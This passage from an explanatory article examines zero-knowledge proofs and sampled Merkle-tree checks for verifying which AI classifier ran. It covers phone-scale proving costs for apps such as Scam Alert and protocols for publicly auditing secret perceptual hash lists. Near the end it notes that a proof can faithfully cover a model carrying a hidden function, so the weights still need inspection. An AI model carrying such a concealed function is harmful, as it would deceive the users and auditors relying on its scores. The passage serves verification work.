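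NanoZK keeps SHA-256 out of its circuits because it takes a large number of additions and multiplications to express. A proof for Scam Alert's model would have a similar problem, since the manifest identifies the weights by their SHA-256 hash. Meta could solve this by adding to the manifest a second commitment of the type the proof system uses. Anyone with the weights could check that the hash and the commitment belonged to the same file.

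The circuit also has to round numbers the same way the app does. Otherwise the proof would cover a slightly different calculation, and a message near the threshold could get a different result.

### Whether a phone could make the proof

Most published measurements are for language models far larger than a scam classifier. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, took 388 seconds to make a proof for Llama-2-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. The proof was 183 KB and took 2.36 seconds to verify.

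Other systems have been slower. *DiFR* cites a general-purpose compiler from 2025 that needed 2,646 seconds per token with the same model. It also repeats an estimate based on zkLLM, which took 986 seconds to make commitments and 803 seconds to make a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. If both steps were repeated for every token, a text of 2,000 tokens would need 23 days of commitments and 18 days of proofs. The 23 days may be too high, since a publisher has to commit to unchanged weights only once, but 18 days of proofs is still impractical.

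A phone classifier is much smaller. The table below starts from zkLLM's 388 seconds and assumes that proving time is proportional to the number of weights and that a phone is 50 times slower than the computer in that test.

| Model | Same computer | Phone, if 50 times slower |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier with 25 million weights | 1.4 s | 69 s |
| scam-guard 0.6B, one run of the model | 33 s | 28 min |
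| Language model with 7 billion weights | 388 s | 5.4 hours |

These estimates are rough because some overhead doesn't shrink with the model. A phone would also need a lot of memory, because many proof systems store each number in 32 bytes, while a compressed classifier stores each weight in one. The 25 million weights would grow from 25 MB to 800 MB, not counting intermediate results. Newer systems that use 4 bytes per number would need 100 MB for the weights.

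A recent phone could therefore plausibly prove the result of one small model while its user waited. This might suit a one-time age check, if the software analysed a single picture instead of a video. It would not suit Scam Alert, which may check dozens of messages a day. Scam Alert also has little need for such a proof, because its warning goes to the phone's owner.

Methods that need less computation give a weaker guarantee. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to every intermediate number with a Merkle tree, then reveals only those along a sampled path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and verification 12.4 milliseconds, but the proof grew to about 3.4 MB.

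If one path had a 20% chance of exposing a substituted model, 20 independent paths would have a 98.8% chance, but could require up to 68 MB of data. The revealed numbers include weights and intermediate results, which might disclose something about a private message or face, so this protocol is better suited to checking a company's server than a user's phone.

### Proving claims about a secret list

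Some detectors compare pictures with a secret list of perceptual hashes instead of running a classifier. Apple's 2021 plan was the best-known example. Scheffler and Mayer (2023) report that civil society groups shared the fear that such systems would be extended to other content. Publishing the list would let people check it but would also help offenders avoid detection.

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, developed protocols that let the public verify three things while the list stays secret:

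- Outside groups have approved the list.
- A particular lawful picture is not on it.
- Users will eventually learn if the system wrongly matched one of their pictures.

The first protocol could have replaced the audit Apple planned to hold on its own premises with a cryptographic certificate that anyone could check. Neither the audit nor the certificate would detect a political picture that all the groups had approved.

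The second could help a newspaper check whether its photograph of a protest was on the list. A common way to prove that something is absent is to commit to the list in sorted order. If the photograph's hash is 57 and two adjacent entries are 41 and 63, then 57 can't be on the list. A zero-knowledge proof can show that such neighbours exist without revealing them. When a system matches pictures by distance, as some perceptual hashing systems do, the prover has to show that no entry is close enough to count as a match.

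A proof like this covers only one picture. The newspaper would have to request a new proof for its next photograph and whenever the list changed.

The third protocol notifies users after a search. The notice can't undo the search, but it gives the user a reason to complain. If many people received notices about the same harmless picture, they could also warn others. Under Apple's plan, neither the phone nor its owner would have learned about individual matches.

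Scheffler and colleagues describe their protocols as practical and compatible with existing matching systems. They also accept that technology alone can't fully settle whether to trust the list or the software around it.

For a secret classifier, outside groups could similarly sign the commitment to the weights, and the publisher could use a proof of inference to show that a particular newspaper article scored below the threshold. If the weights were public, as Meta promises for Scam Alert, readers could run the article through the model themselves.

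### False inputs and harmful functions

An enclave or a zero-knowledge proof can establish which computation a machine ran, but not whether that computation is harmful. Either could correctly show that a model with a hidden function gave a message a score of 0.93, so somebody still has to examine the weights.

Proving which model ran does not prove that its input was genuine. A zero-knowledge proof that the holder of a digital identity document is over 18 relies on a birth date that the issuer has checked and signed, although a teenager may still borrow an adult's document. A video of a face has no issuer to vouch for it. Phone makers could build cameras that sign their pictures, which would make it harder for software to replace the video, but these cameras would also sign pictures of a screen playing another video.
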